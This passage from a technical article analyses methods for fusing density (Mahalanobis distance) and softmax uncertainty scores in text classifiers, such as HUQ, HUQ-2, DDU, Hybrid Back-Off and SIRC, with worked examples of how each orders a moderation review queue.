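It is unclear which option the HUQ experiments used. Vazhentsev and colleagues write only that they rank instances in "some dataset D". Earlier in the paper, D denotes the training set. But they also require a higher score always to have a strictly higher rank, which a count guarantees only if the texts being ranked belong to D. This suggests that D is the test set here. (For some inputs, HUQ ranks only within the in-distribution part of D.) The team's published code is the first place to check when reproducing the results.

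A related implementation shows how easily the details go wrong, though it does not settle the question. It comes from LM-Polygraph, a library for uncertainty in text generation whose developers include some of HUQ's authors. *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.ppl_md* averages the ranks of perplexity and MD, ranking each new score by the number of reference scores at or below it. It fits MD on 70% of the training embeddings and takes the MD reference scores from the other 30%, but it takes the perplexity reference scores from the training data with no such split.

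New inputs, however, get their MD from a fit on all the training embeddings, which is slightly better and so gives slightly smaller distances. In the Gaussian calculation with 10,000 training texts, the reference distances average about 863 and the distances for new inputs about 832, so a typical new text has a density rank of roughly 0.25 instead of 0.5. Scoring new inputs with the 70% fit would remove the mismatch.

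### A rank is not a probability of error

Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, independently tested HUQ on classifying sentences as simple or complex. They describe HUQ as ranking each test text within the dataset. They found that HUQ was much better at ranking texts by how likely they were to be misclassified than at calibration. One of their calibration measures is average confidence minus accuracy, where confidence is one minus the normalised uncertainty score and a perfect result is 0. HUQ with MD scored −0.33 on Arabic and −0.39 on English.

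Ranking almost entirely explains these numbers. Ranks within a test set are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they average about 0.5, and so does any weighted average of two of them. Average confidence is therefore about 0.5 regardless of the classifier's accuracy. The class sizes and recalls in the paper imply an accuracy of about 0.83 for Arabic and 0.89 for English, and subtracting these from 0.5 gives −0.33 and −0.39. A held-out reference set from the same source would give nearly the same result, so we can't tell from the match which set the code used.

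Selective classification uses only the order of the fused scores, so they do not need to be probabilities. But a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of a mistake, and showing it to moderators as one would mislead them. Turning the score into an error probability takes a further step, such as measuring the error rate at each score level on labelled held-out texts.

### Other ways to put the scores on one scale

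Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest reference score and divides by the range. This assumes that future scores will have similar extremes. Z-scoring subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which assumes that one standard deviation means about the same for both scores. That is doubtful here, because SR bunches near zero with a long upper tail, while MD in many dimensions is nearly symmetric.

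A third method converts MD to a probability under a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables. If a class is Gaussian with a known centre and covariance, its members' squared distances from the centre follow this distribution, with one degree of freedom per dimension. Venkataramanan and colleagues define their uncertainty score as the probability that a member of the class would be closer to the centre than the input is. *ProEval* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models, uses a quantile of the distribution as a cut-off, and its method abstains when the squared distance exceeds it.

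Applied to the MDs in the example, the methods give:

| Method | X (MD 760) | Y (MD 840) | Y, if the largest reference MD were 9,000 | New text with MD 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Min-max | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 63 |
| Z-score | −0.51 | 1.61 | −0.31 | 218 |
| Chi-squared | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The fourth column shows why ranks are the safer default. One garbled text in the reference set pushes the min-max scores and z-scores of all ordinary texts close together, so the density signal has almost no effect on the sum. Min-max scaling (without clipping at 1) and z-scores do better in the last column, because they would put a text with an MD of 9,000 at the front of the queue.

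Chi-squared conversion needs no reference set, but it depends on the Gaussian assumption and on accurate estimates of the centre and covariance. In 768 dimensions, the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution is 834. After a fit on 10,000 texts, the average MD of ordinary new texts is 832, so a cut-off at 834, meant to reject 5% of them, would reject nearly half. Ranking against held-out texts avoids this problem because their distances are inflated in the same way.

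Venkataramanan and colleagues have a better case for the conversion than most users would. They reduce the dimensions with PCA, and during training they split any class with many missed examples into clusters that are closer to Gaussian. With 50 dimensions instead of 768, the same 10,000 texts would give new texts an average of 50.3, almost no inflation. One minus the score is the share of a class's members that would lie at least as far out as the input, so they go too far in reading it as the probability that the input belongs to the class. In the earlier two-dimensional example, text R lies midway between the two centres and gets 0.32 for each class, so the two values add up to 0.64 rather than 1.

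The conversion also leaves SR unchanged. Half of the ten reference texts have an SR below 0.02, while their converted MDs are spread over most of the range from 0 to 1. If the two were added, the converted MD would still determine most comparisons, so SR would need its own transformation.

### Letting labelled data set the scale

A regression can learn how to scale the scores as well as how to weight them. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) adds ODIN, a detection score based on the softmax output, to the inputs of a logistic regression on MD scores from several layers. This improved detection of unfamiliar images, including kinds that the regression had not been trained on, but made the detector less robust to unseen kinds of adversarial examples. The regression also needs labeled examples of what it should detect, which ranking does not.

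*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) treats each score as a separate statistical test of whether an image is unfamiliar, then combines the tests instead of adding the scores. Its detection rate varied less across kinds of unfamiliar images than that of any single score. The method is better suited to deciding whether an input is familiar than to ordering a queue by the risk of a mistake.

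In the most direct comparison of ranking with regression, Ren and colleagues found that ranking did about as well without any quality labels. They trained a linear regression on a random 10% of the data to predict output quality from perplexity and the density scores, and compared it with the plain sum of two percentile ranks. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For summaries from all the datasets together, τ with human ratings was 0.422 for the regression, 0.415 for the best rank sum and 0.300 for perplexity alone. For translations, where an automatic quality measure replaced the ratings, τ was 0.361 for the best rank sum and 0.352 for the regression. The human ratings covered only 100 summaries from each of four datasets, so the small gap on summaries is weak evidence that regression is better.

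The same experiment also showed a weakness of equal weights. On summaries of articles like those in the training data, the input's density score was almost useless alone (τ = 0.015), and adding its rank to that of perplexity lowered τ from 0.256 to 0.186. Ranking gives every score the same spread, even one that carries almost no information about mistakes.

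## Switching between the signals by region

A weighted sum of ranks gives the density score the same weight for every text, whereas switching varies that weight by region. The softmax score may be enough alone where training data are plentiful, while the density score may add useful information elsewhere.

### DDU's two-step rule

DDU switched between the signals before HUQ did. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, use the density to decide whether an input is familiar and consult the softmax only if it is:

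1. Compute the density of the input's embedding. If it is below a threshold, label the input out-of-distribution and stop.
2. Otherwise, compute the entropy of the class probabilities. High entropy means the input is ambiguous, and low entropy means it is clear.

The paper sets the density threshold from the training data and counts every point with a density below the "99% quantile" as out-of-distribution. Taken literally, that would reject 99% of the training set, so the intended threshold is presumably the density that 99% of training examples exceed. The paper's sample code has a similar error. It flags an input when its log-density is above the threshold, which would reject the familiar inputs.

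Mukhoti and colleagues give two reasons for ignoring the softmax on unfamiliar inputs. One is that, by definition, an input that never occurs in the data distribution has no labels there, so the softmax has no aleatoric uncertainty to measure.

The other reason is that the softmax is inconsistent on inputs unlike the training data. The team trained five networks on the same toy data. Entropy was reliably high for ambiguous points like those in the training data, but for unfamiliar points it could be high or low, depending on the network.

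When several networks average their class probabilities, the entropy of the average equals the networks' mean entropy plus a term for their disagreement. Suppose the entropy of the average is 0.6 for two inputs, with disagreement of 0.4 on the first and 0.1 on the second. The mean entropies are then 0.2 and 0.5, so at least one network has lower entropy on the first input, even though the networks disagree more about it. Someone who had trained only that network would think the less familiar input was safer.

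The team also tested the rule on images of handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones but took arbitrary values on the clothing. Density separated digits from clothing, provided the network had residual connections and spectral normalisation, but it did not separate clear digits from ambiguous ones.

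DDU outputs a type of uncertainty, which is useful for choosing what to label next because labels for ambiguous examples teach a classifier little. An abstaining filter should send both ambiguous and unfamiliar texts to a person, so it needs a single queue, which DDU doesn't define. According to *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library for uncertainty methods, the library's default version of DDU has no combined score, and selective prediction falls back to softmax entropy without using the density.

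The obvious way to build a queue from DDU is to put all out-of-distribution texts first and sort the rest by entropy. If the threshold is at a density rank of 0.99, a text with a density rank of 0.991 and a softmax rank of 0.01 would go to the moderator before a text with a density rank of 0.98 and a softmax rank of 1.0, although the classifier is confident about the first and very unsure about the second.

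Vazhentsev and colleagues criticise this weakness because classifiers generalise to some extent beyond their training data. The digit experiment does not contradict them, because clothing differs from digits much more than a comment with new slang differs from ordinary comments. Their own tests support the criticism. Outside the in-distribution region, the best fusion weight lay strictly between 0 and 1 on seven of eight datasets, so both ranks contributed.

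### HUQ's three cases

HUQ keeps DDU's idea of regions but mixes the scores where DDU would use density alone. It has two thresholds. A text is in the in-distribution region if its density score is at or below δmin, and it is also in the ambiguous region if its softmax score is above δmax. With MD and SR as the scores, the algorithm for a new text is:

1. Compute MD and SR.
2. If MD is above δmin, the text is outside the in-distribution region. Its score is (1−α)e + αa, with both ranks taken over the whole reference set.
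3. If MD is at or below δmin and SR is above δmax, the text is ambiguous. Its score is its softmax rank over the whole reference set.
4. If MD is at or below δmin and SR is at or below δmax, the text is clear. Its score is its softmax rank among the in-distribution reference examples only.

Vazhentsev and colleagues consider clear in-distribution predictions the most trustworthy and ambiguous ones the most error-prone. They rank clear texts within a small subset, which keeps their uncertainty scores low, and ambiguous texts within the whole set, which keeps their scores high.

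HUQ defines "in-distribution" unusually strictly. The highest δmin the team tried appears to be the 20th percentile, so at least 80% of the examples that define the percentile fall outside the region, even though they come from the same source as the rest. By contrast, DDU rejects about 1% of its training data, if its threshold is read sensibly. HUQ therefore uses the weighted sum for most texts and switches between the signals only for an unusually familiar minority.

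Vazhentsev and Khamadeev contrast HUQ with earlier methods that used a threshold to choose between the two types of error. But HUQ also has two thresholds, and its scores can change abruptly at both.

The 2023 paper takes the percentiles from the training set, where both MD and SR are too low. In the earlier Gaussian calculation with 10,000 training texts, fewer than 1% of new texts would have an MD below the training set's 10th percentile, so a region meant to hold a tenth of the texts would be almost empty. The resulting δmax would also be too low, so the method would classify too many familiar texts as ambiguous. Taking the percentiles from held-out texts avoids both problems.

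### An example with 1,000 reference texts

Suppose the reference set has 1,000 texts, δmin is at its 10th percentile, δmax is at its 90th, and α = 0.5. The in-distribution region then contains 100 reference texts. The scores below are counts out of 1,000, so a softmax rank of 0.901 is written as 901.

| New text | Density rank e | Softmax rank a | Treatment | HUQ score | Weighted sum alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
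| K | 0.050 | 0.899 | clear | at most 100 | 474.5 |
| L | 0.050 | 0.901 | ambiguous | 901 | 475.5 |
| M | 0.500 | 1.000 | weighted sum | 750 | 750 |
| N | 0.950 | 0.200 | weighted sum | 575 | 575 |
| T | 0.099 | 0.950 | ambiguous | 950 | 524.5 |
| V | 0.100 | 0.950 | weighted sum | 525 | 525 |

K and L are equally familiar, and their softmax ranks differ by 0.002. But K is just below δmax, so HUQ compares it with only the 100 in-distribution examples and gives it a rank of at most 100. L is just above δmax and gets a rank of 901. A small change in SR can therefore move a text from among the most trusted predictions to near the front of the review queue.

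The score also jumps at δmin, in a direction that depends on SR. V's score is 425 points lower than T's, although they have the same softmax rank and V is only very slightly less familiar. For a text with a softmax rank of 0.5, crossing δmin instead raises the score from at most 100 to 300.

The most serious problem is that L goes to the moderator before M, although M is more uncertain on both signals. M is less familiar than L (0.5 against 0.05) and has a higher softmax rank (1.0 against 0.901), but HUQ scores M 750 and L 901. No weighted sum of the two ranks could produce this order.

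The violation does not depend on α being 0.5. Compare an ambiguous text with a text outside the in-distribution region that has the same softmax rank a. The ambiguous text scores a, and the other scores (1−α)e + αa. The difference is

a − [(1−α)e + αa] = (1−α)(a − e).

For any α below 1, the less familiar text therefore scores lower whenever its density rank is below its softmax rank. An ambiguous text in this example has a softmax rank of at least 0.9, so the less familiar text would need a density rank at least that high to avoid scoring lower.

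HUQ's special treatment of ambiguous texts keeps familiar ones from being ranked too low. A familiar text has a low density rank, which lowers its weighted sum even when the classifier is very unsure. If the two ranks were independent, a plain weighted sum would place L behind about 55% of all texts, so a moderator with limited time might never see it. HUQ places it behind only about 3%. But HUQ overcorrects, because it replaces the weighted sum with the full softmax rank instead of raising the score by a smaller amount.

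HUQ has no equivalent rule for a text that is extremely unfamiliar but gets a confident prediction. With α = 0.5, a text with a density rank of 1 and a softmax rank of 0 scores 500, which is far below L. DDU would put that text at the front.

In their medical paper, Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous in-distribution texts can outrank unfamiliar texts near the decision boundary. They also identify a problem with ranking over different subsets of the validation set, and designed HUQ-2 to address both problems.

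### Why the ranks must be counts

The example works only if a rank is a count, or a count divided by the size of the whole reference set. The usual normalised rank is a count divided by the size of the set used for ranking, which for clear texts is the in-distribution subset.

A clear text with a higher SR than 80 of the 100 in-distribution examples has a score of 80 out of 1,000 when the score is a count, which makes it one of the most trusted predictions. If the score were a share of the subset instead, it would be 0.80, above M at 0.75. Clear texts would then be spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, and HUQ would no longer rank them as more trustworthy than other texts.

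Code that returns percentiles can easily introduce this mistake, because the same function gives a sensible answer in the other two cases. Dividing by 1,000 every time fixes it and keeps a clear text's score at or below 0.10. This limit depends on the size of the in-distribution region, so raising δmin to the 20th percentile raises the limit to 0.20.

The 2023 paper's formulas define a rank as a position in a sorted dataset, which suggests a count, but the scores in its table of example texts are between 0 and 1. The table includes no clear texts, so it doesn't show how the code handled them.

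### The three cases on real posts

The paper's one example from the ambiguous region is the Jigsaw post in which one user tells another to learn to type. Its MD rank is 0.16 and its SR rank is 0.93, where a rank is the share of the test set with lower scores. The MD rank is below that run's δmin of 0.2, so the post counts as in-distribution and its HUQ score equals its SR rank, 0.93. (The paper's discussion calls this threshold α, but its table lists it as δmin.) A weighted sum with α = 0.5 would give about 0.55.

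HUQ therefore placed this mistake near the front of the queue, whereas averaging would have left it in the middle. But the dataset's label is probably wrong, so a moderator might well have confirmed the classifier's answer. The post is more useful as an illustration of the rule than as evidence that the rule helps.

HUQ uses the weighted sum for all the other examples. It gives the harmless sentence "He was really scared" 0.25, which largely corrects MD's false alarm. The misclassified joke about Ebola gets 0.66, which preserves most of MD's high score. But a correctly classified ToxiGen sentence about American taxpayers also gets 0.66, because both of its scores are too high (0.91 and 0.53), and neither switching nor averaging can correct a false alarm that appears in both signals.

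### How much the thresholds matter

Using ELECTRA and MD, Vazhentsev and colleagues varied one setting at a time and held the others at their selected values. Both thresholds affected AUC-RC, but less than α did. The difference is clearest on ImplicitHate, a hate-speech dataset, where the plot for δmax spans only about one point around an AUC-RC of 386, compared with about 18 points for α.

δmax has a small effect partly because few texts are in the ambiguous region. In the example with 1,000 reference texts, the region would hold about 1% of texts if the two ranks were independent. Moving 1% of the queue, even a long way, has a limited effect on an average over all coverages. It can still matter to a team that reviews only 2% or 3% of its traffic, since ambiguous texts could make up a large share of the texts it reviews.

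The selected thresholds also show how often HUQ used switching at all. These are the values from the runs in which the team varied α:

| Dataset | δmin | δmax | Treatments in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 0 | 0.96 | weighted sum only |
| SST-5 | 0 | 0.90 | weighted sum only |
| Amazon reviews | 0 | 1.00 | weighted sum only |
| 20 News Groups | 0.07 | 1.00 | weighted sum, clear |
| ImplicitHate | 0.19 | 1.00 | weighted sum, clear |
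| Twitter | 0.05 | 0.90 | all three |
| ToxiGen | 0.12 | 0.90 | all three |
| Jigsaw | 0.15 | 0.97 | all three |

With δmin at 0, the in-distribution region is practically empty, so HUQ becomes the weighted rank sum for every text. The team selected this value by validation for ParaDetox, SST-5 and the Amazon reviews, and also for 20 News Groups in the runs where they varied δmin itself.

A δmax of 1 removes the ambiguous region instead. On ImplicitHate, this meant that a familiar text would count as clear even if the classifier was almost evenly split between classes. If the code ranked by counts, such a text's score would be at most 0.19. The settings chosen on validation data treat the most familiar fifth of the texts as reliable whatever their SR, which is the opposite of the reasoning behind the ambiguous region.

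Only three of the eight runs used the complete algorithm. Vazhentsev and colleagues conclude that all of HUQ's components are crucial for the best results, but their ablations only partly support this. HUQ uses ranking and weighting on every dataset. The thresholds help on some datasets, but tuning turned them off on others.

The selected values also vary between runs. On ToxiGen, δmin is 0.12, 0.07 or 0.04, depending on which setting the team was varying. Some variation is normal because the team trained five models per dataset and tuned each separately. A threshold with little effect on AUC-RC is also hard to estimate precisely from a validation set.

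However, the choice can greatly change the score of a single text, and an average over the whole test set can hide this. The Jigsaw post scored 0.93 in a run where δmin was 0.2. In the Jigsaw run in the table, δmin is 0.15 and α is 0.3. If the post's ranks were the same there, it would fall just outside the in-distribution region and score 0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.93 = 0.39.

### The printed search grid

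Anyone reproducing HUQ will find a discrepancy in the thresholds. The paper lists candidate values of 0%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.15% and 0.2% for δmin, and 0.9%, 0.95% and 1.0% for δmax. If these percentages are taken literally, the largest δmin would put only 2 of 1,000 reference texts in the in-distribution region.

The percent signs are almost certainly a mistake, and the numbers are fractions, because the plots vary δmin from 0 to 0.30 and δmax from 0.80 to 1.00. The Jigsaw post is further evidence, since its MD of 0.16 makes it in-distribution if δmin is 20% but not if δmin is 0.2%. The largest candidate for δmin therefore puts 200 of 1,000 reference texts in the in-distribution region.

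Even if the printed grid is read as fractions, it does not include several of the values selected in the plots, such as 0.07, 0.12 and 0.97. The team presumably used a finer grid for the plots, so it is uncertain whether the main results come from the same search.

### HUQ without the regions

Some later work describes HUQ without its regions, omitting δmin, δmax and the separate treatment of ambiguous inputs. Khallaf and Sharoff write that it ranks each text by both signals and then combines the ranks. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), which applies the method to text generation, describes it as converting perplexity and MD to percentiles relative to the training data and then averaging them.

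This simpler version has no jumps, and a text that is worse on both signals never gets a lower score. It also matches what validation selected on three of the eight datasets in the table. But familiar, ambiguous texts again end up in the middle of the queue because of their low density rank. A reader should check whether the code has any thresholds before treating a result published under HUQ's name as evidence about switching.

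## Replacing fixed regions with continuous weights

Vazhentsev and colleagues designed HUQ-2 to remove the two faults they found in HUQ. In HUQ, familiar, ambiguous texts can outrank unfamiliar ones near the decision boundary, and HUQ computes its ranks from different subsets of the validation set. HUQ-2 has no regions. It ranks every text against the whole validation set, and the weight of each rank changes gradually with the other rank.

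### The HUQ-2 formula

With normalised ranks, the score is

U = (1−α)e²(1 − a/c) + αa²(1 − e/c).

As before, e is the density rank, a is the softmax rank and α is the fusion weight. The new setting c is 1, 2 or 3, whichever works best on validation data.

Squaring makes extreme ranks count for more than middling ones. In a plain sum with α = 0.5, a text with ranks of 0.9 and 0.1 scores the same as a text with 0.5 on both. After squaring, the first scores 0.41 and the second 0.25, before any discount. Vazhentsev and colleagues wanted one type of uncertainty to take priority where it is strong, and squaring achieves this without a threshold.

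Each factor in brackets reduces the contribution of one signal as the other rises, and a larger c weakens this effect. The factor can remove at most the whole contribution at c = 1, half of it at c = 2, and a third at c = 3. The stated purpose is to balance the two types of uncertainty more precisely. For a very familiar text, e² is close to 0 and 1 − e/c is close to 1, so the score is roughly αa² and the softmax rank sets the order, much as in HUQ.

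The paper's formula uses rank counts and divides the counts inside the discounts by N, the number of validation texts. Dividing the whole expression by N² gives the version above and leaves the order unchanged. However, the counts must come from a set of N texts. If the code ranked within a test set of 2N texts, the discount at c = 1 would reach 1 − 2 = −1 for a text at the top, and a high rank would count as evidence of safety.

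The example texts from the previous section show what changes. All columns use α = 0.5, and only the order within a column matters.

| Text | e | a | HUQ | HUQ-2, c = 1 | HUQ-2, c = 2 | HUQ-2, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.050 | 0.899 | at most 0.100 | 0.384 | 0.395 | 0.398 |
| L | 0.050 | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0.386 | 0.396 | 0.400 |
| M | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.438 | 0.500 |
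| N | 0.950 | 0.200 | 0.575 | 0.362 | 0.417 | 0.435 |
| T | 0.099 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.407 | 0.431 | 0.440 |
| V | 0.100 | 0.950 | 0.525 | 0.406 | 0.431 | 0.440 |

Continuous weights remove the jumps. K and L, which HUQ put at opposite ends of the queue, now have almost the same score, and so do T and V. M is worse than L on both signals, so it should come ahead of L, and it does with c = 2 or 3. With c = 1, M comes last of the six because its softmax rank of 1 cancels the density term and its density rank of 0.5 halves the softmax term.

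### When more uncertainty lowers the score

M's fall at c = 1 is an extreme case of a general property of the formula, which the HUQ-2 paper does not discuss. Take α = 0.5 and c = 2, and consider texts at the very top of the density ranking, with e = 1:

- at a = 0, the score is 0.5
- at a = 0.5, the score is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.4375
- at a = 1, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

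If two texts are equally unfamiliar, the one the classifier is moderately unsure about therefore scores lower than the one it is confident about. A text can even score lower than another when it is worse on both signals. For example, a text with e = 1 and a = 0.5 scores 0.4375, which is lower than the 0.451 for a text with e = 0.95 and a = 0.

The partial derivative shows when this happens:

∂U/∂a = 2αa(1 − e/c) − (1−α)e²/c.

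The first term is the gain from a higher softmax rank, and the second is the loss from discounting the density term more heavily. The loss is larger when

a < (1−α)e² / (2α(c − e)).

For any α strictly between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is positive whenever e is above 0, so the score of every text that is not at the bottom of the density ranking first falls as its softmax rank rises from 0. The range over which the score falls depends on α and c. If the two ranks were independent and α were 0.5, a small increase in softmax rank would lower the score of about 43% of texts at c = 1, 14% at c = 2 and 7% at c = 3. A smaller α widens the range. At c = 2 and e = 1, the score falls all the way from a = 0 to a = 1 for any α up to one third.

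The plain weighted sum (1−α)e + αa has constant partial derivatives, 1−α and α. Neither is negative, so the sum cannot produce a reversal.

At c = 1, the problem affects the texts that most need review. When e and a have the same value t, the score is t²(1 − t/c) for any α. At c = 1, this peaks at t = 2/3 and then falls to 0, so **a text at the top of both rankings gets the lowest possible score**. A text with 0.95 on both signals scores 0.045, slightly less than a text with 0.25 on both, so a filter with this setting would publish the first text before the second. At c = 2 and c = 3, the score keeps rising as t increases to 1.

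Even then, a text at the top of both rankings does not always come first. It scores 1 − 1/c, while a text at the top of one ranking and the bottom of the other scores 1−α or α. At c = 2, the text at the top of both rankings scores 0.5, so it ties for first place if α is 0.5 and otherwise ranks below a text at the top of only one. At c = 3, it scores 0.67 and comes first as long as α is between one third and two thirds.

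The formula is symmetric, so unfamiliarity can lower the score as well as raise it, which is a weaker form of HUQ's first fault. Suppose a text has a softmax rank of 0.95, with α = 0.5 and c = 2. Its score is 0.451 at e = 0, falls to 0.403 at e = 0.43, and returns to 0.451 at about e = 0.86. A familiar, ambiguous text therefore still outranks most less familiar texts that are equally ambiguous. The drop is much smaller than in HUQ, where crossing δmin moved a text from 0.950 to 0.525. With c = 3, the score returns to its starting value by e = 0.44.

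HUQ-2 also cannot reduce to the softmax ranking. Setting α = 1 removes the density score from the plain sum, but in HUQ-2 it leaves a²(1 − e/c), which gives less familiar texts a lower uncertainty score. At c = 2, a text with a softmax rank of 0.8 scores 0.64 if it is as familiar as possible and 0.32 if it is as unfamiliar as possible. Yet in one of the medical paper's experiments, where the system could withhold individual diagnosis codes, the curves for HUQ-2 and the softmax score alone overlap. Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute this to the settings chosen on validation data. Either the curves are close but not identical, or the code differs from the printed formula.

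### Could a reversal be right?

A score can fall as one signal rises and still be right. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) applies the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result from statistics, to selective classification. The best possible score is the ratio of how common an input is among the classifier's correct predictions to how common it is among its mistakes, or any increasing transformation of that ratio. If highly unfamiliar texts with middling SR were misclassified less often than highly unfamiliar texts with very low SR, HUQ-2 would be right to rank them in that order.

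There is little reason to expect that pattern, because more confident predictions are usually more accurate, even if the link weakens on unfamiliar text. To check, a team with labelled validation data can take the texts with the highest density ranks, split them by softmax rank and compare the groups' error rates.

Heng and Soh combine a distance score and a score based on the classifier's outputs with a linear sum. Their argument treats the sum as a product of two likelihood ratios, which works exactly when each score is the logarithm of its own ratio. Ranks are not logarithms of likelihood ratios, so the argument does not prove that a rank sum is optimal, but it does give a reason to start from a sum that increases with each signal.

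The discount has a benefit to set against the reversals, because it keeps texts that are extreme on only one signal near the front. With independent ranks and α = 0.5, these shares of all texts would come before text L, which is ambiguous but familiar:

| Rule | Texts ahead of L | Can reverse the order? |
|---|---|---|
| HUQ | about 3% | yes |
| HUQ-2, c = 2 | about 17% | yes |
| Larger of the two ranks | about 19% | no |
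| Squared ranks, no discount | about 36% | no |
| Plain weighted sum | about 55% | no |

Taking the larger of the two ranks gives L nearly the same place as HUQ-2 does and never lowers a score when a rank rises. However, it ignores the smaller rank, so agreement between the signals does not raise the score. Vazhentsev and colleagues did not report results for either of the simpler alternatives. In their results, HUQ-2 did better than HUQ in some cases and worse in others. It is unclear how often the reversals affected these results, because the paper's list of training settings omits the values of c and α that were selected in validation. Anyone using the formula can limit the reversals by removing 1 from the candidates for c.

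### Hybrid Back-Off: familiarity as a weight

HUQ and HUQ-2 treat unfamiliar inputs as more likely to be misclassified. Another uncertainty score may also stop working on such inputs. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) build Hybrid Back-Off (HBO) on this second idea in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They designed it for language models' short answers to questions and did not test it on classifiers.

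HBO combines two scores. The first comes from a probe, a small network that uses a language model's internal states to predict whether the model's answer is correct. The probe is trained on labelled examples. The second score is the probability the model assigns to its own answer, where a low probability means high uncertainty. This score needs no labelled examples, so it does not depend on how close the input is to a training set. HBO converts both scores to ranks between 0 and 1.

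MD then sets the weights. Let R be the rank of the input's MD among the training examples' distances, divided by one more than the number of training examples. The weights are

w = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and w = 1 otherwise

HBO score = (1 − w) × probe rank + w × probability rank.

Suppose an answer has a probe rank of 0.9 and a probability rank of 0.3. If R = 0.2, then w = 0.7 and the score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48. If R = 0.6, then w = 1, so the probe has no influence and the score is 0.3. The probe's weight is at most one half, and it is zero for any input further out than half of the training set.

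MD is never added to the total. In the example, greater unfamiliarity lowers the score from 0.48 to 0.3 because the probe had flagged the answer and HBO no longer relies on the probe. Two answers with R = 0.6 and R = 1 get the same score if their probability ranks are equal. When the signals disagree on a very unfamiliar input, HBO follows the model's own probability. Its performance under shift therefore depends on whether that probability still separates good answers from bad ones far from the training data. Stacey and colleagues report that the method does not carry over to long answers and summaries.

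For a fixed R, a higher rank on either of the two scores HBO adds can only raise the total, so HBO has none of HUQ-2's reversals between those scores. It also has no settings to tune. The team compared two versions on one question-answering dataset and kept the better one. The rejected version used R and 1 − R as the weights, which would have given the probe a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.3 at R = 0.2.

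HBO computes R by ranking a new input's MD against distances from the training set, which tend to be too small. A typical new input can then have an R well above 0.5 even if it comes from the same source, which would switch off the probe where it works best. This did not happen in every case. On short answers from the training distribution, with the model Llama-3.1-8B, HBO scored 0.66 on a normalised measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is random, compared with 0.57 for the probability score alone and 0.63 for the probe alone, so the probe must have kept some weight. HBO computes the other two ranks from the whole test set, which Stacey and colleagues list as a limitation because a live system scores inputs one at a time.

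A version for text classifiers could replace the answer's probability with SR, but it would also need a probe trained to predict the classifier's mistakes. Using MD as both the second score and the weight would change what the method does.

### SIRC: adjusting the softmax score only at the extremes

*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) introduced Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), which does not use ranks, for image classifiers that must reject both their own mistakes and images of classes they never learned. Xia and Bouganis observed that many detectors of unfamiliar images improve on the softmax score partly by giving misclassified familiar images higher familiarity scores. This helps if the only aim is to find unfamiliar images, but hurts if the system should also reject mistakes.

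SIRC therefore keeps the softmax score as the main signal and lets a second score change it only when that second score is unusual. With the highest class probability as the main signal, the default settings and the sign reversed so that high means uncertain, the formula becomes

U = SR × (1 + e^(t−3)).

In this formula, e is the constant 2.718…, not the density rank, and t is the number of standard deviations by which the input is less familiar than the average in-distribution input. The multiplier is 1.05 for an average input, 2 at three standard deviations and about 21 at six. The ranking therefore follows SR almost exactly within the normal range, but beyond it unfamiliarity quickly becomes the main factor.

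The worked example from the section on ranks shows how SIRC differs from a rank sum. Its reference MDs have a mean of 779 and a standard deviation of 38. Text X, with an SR of 0.35 and an MD of 760, gets a SIRC score of 0.36. Text Y, with an SR of 0.003 and an MD of 840, gets 0.004, so its unfamiliarity has little effect, whereas the rank sum put it close behind X. But a text with the same SR as Y would overtake X once its MD passed about 1,070. A text with an MD of 9,000 would rank first, whereas the rank sum left it behind X.

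The one exception is when rounding makes SR exactly 0. The product is then 0 however unfamiliar the text is, so the code should compute SR from the other classes' probabilities.

SIRC increases with both scores, so it never reverses a ranking on which they agree. It needs only the mean and standard deviation of the second score on familiar data, with no labelled mistakes or unfamiliar examples. Instead of MD, Xia and Bouganis used the size of the feature vector as the second score and, separately, the size of the part of it outside the main directions of variation in the training data.

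At a threshold that kept 95% of correct predictions, SIRC with the second of these and a ResNet-50 network reduced the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 43.3% to 35.0%, averaged over nine datasets. Across all versions, the AUROC for telling mistakes from correct predictions on familiar images fell by less than 0.2 percentage points.

SIRC also performed well on frames from colonoscopy videos, where the second score was worse than random. A competing method that adds this score linearly to one based on the classifier's outputs wrongly accepted 45% of the frames, compared with 14% for the output-based score alone. Xia and Bouganis found that SIRC, with softmax entropy as its main signal, lost less than one percentage point.

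SIRC's design assumes that the second score does not separate right from wrong predictions on familiar inputs. That held for the image features in the paper, but it is doubtful for MD in text. On ParaDetox, MD was much better than SR at ranking wrong predictions as more uncertain than right ones. If most of that advantage came from texts within the normal range of distances, SIRC would discard it, while a rank sum would use it.

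### A Mahalanobis veto

The last alternative replaces the single score with two separate checks. In *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes*, Morales-Sánchez, Montalvo and Martínez (2026) present a system that predicts from a patient's notes whether there are grounds for suspecting HIV. The system decides automatically only if the case passes both checks, and otherwise refers it to a physician.

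1. The first check uses conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels designed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The case passes if the set contains exactly one label. Two labels mean that the evidence fits both, and an empty set means that it fits neither well enough.
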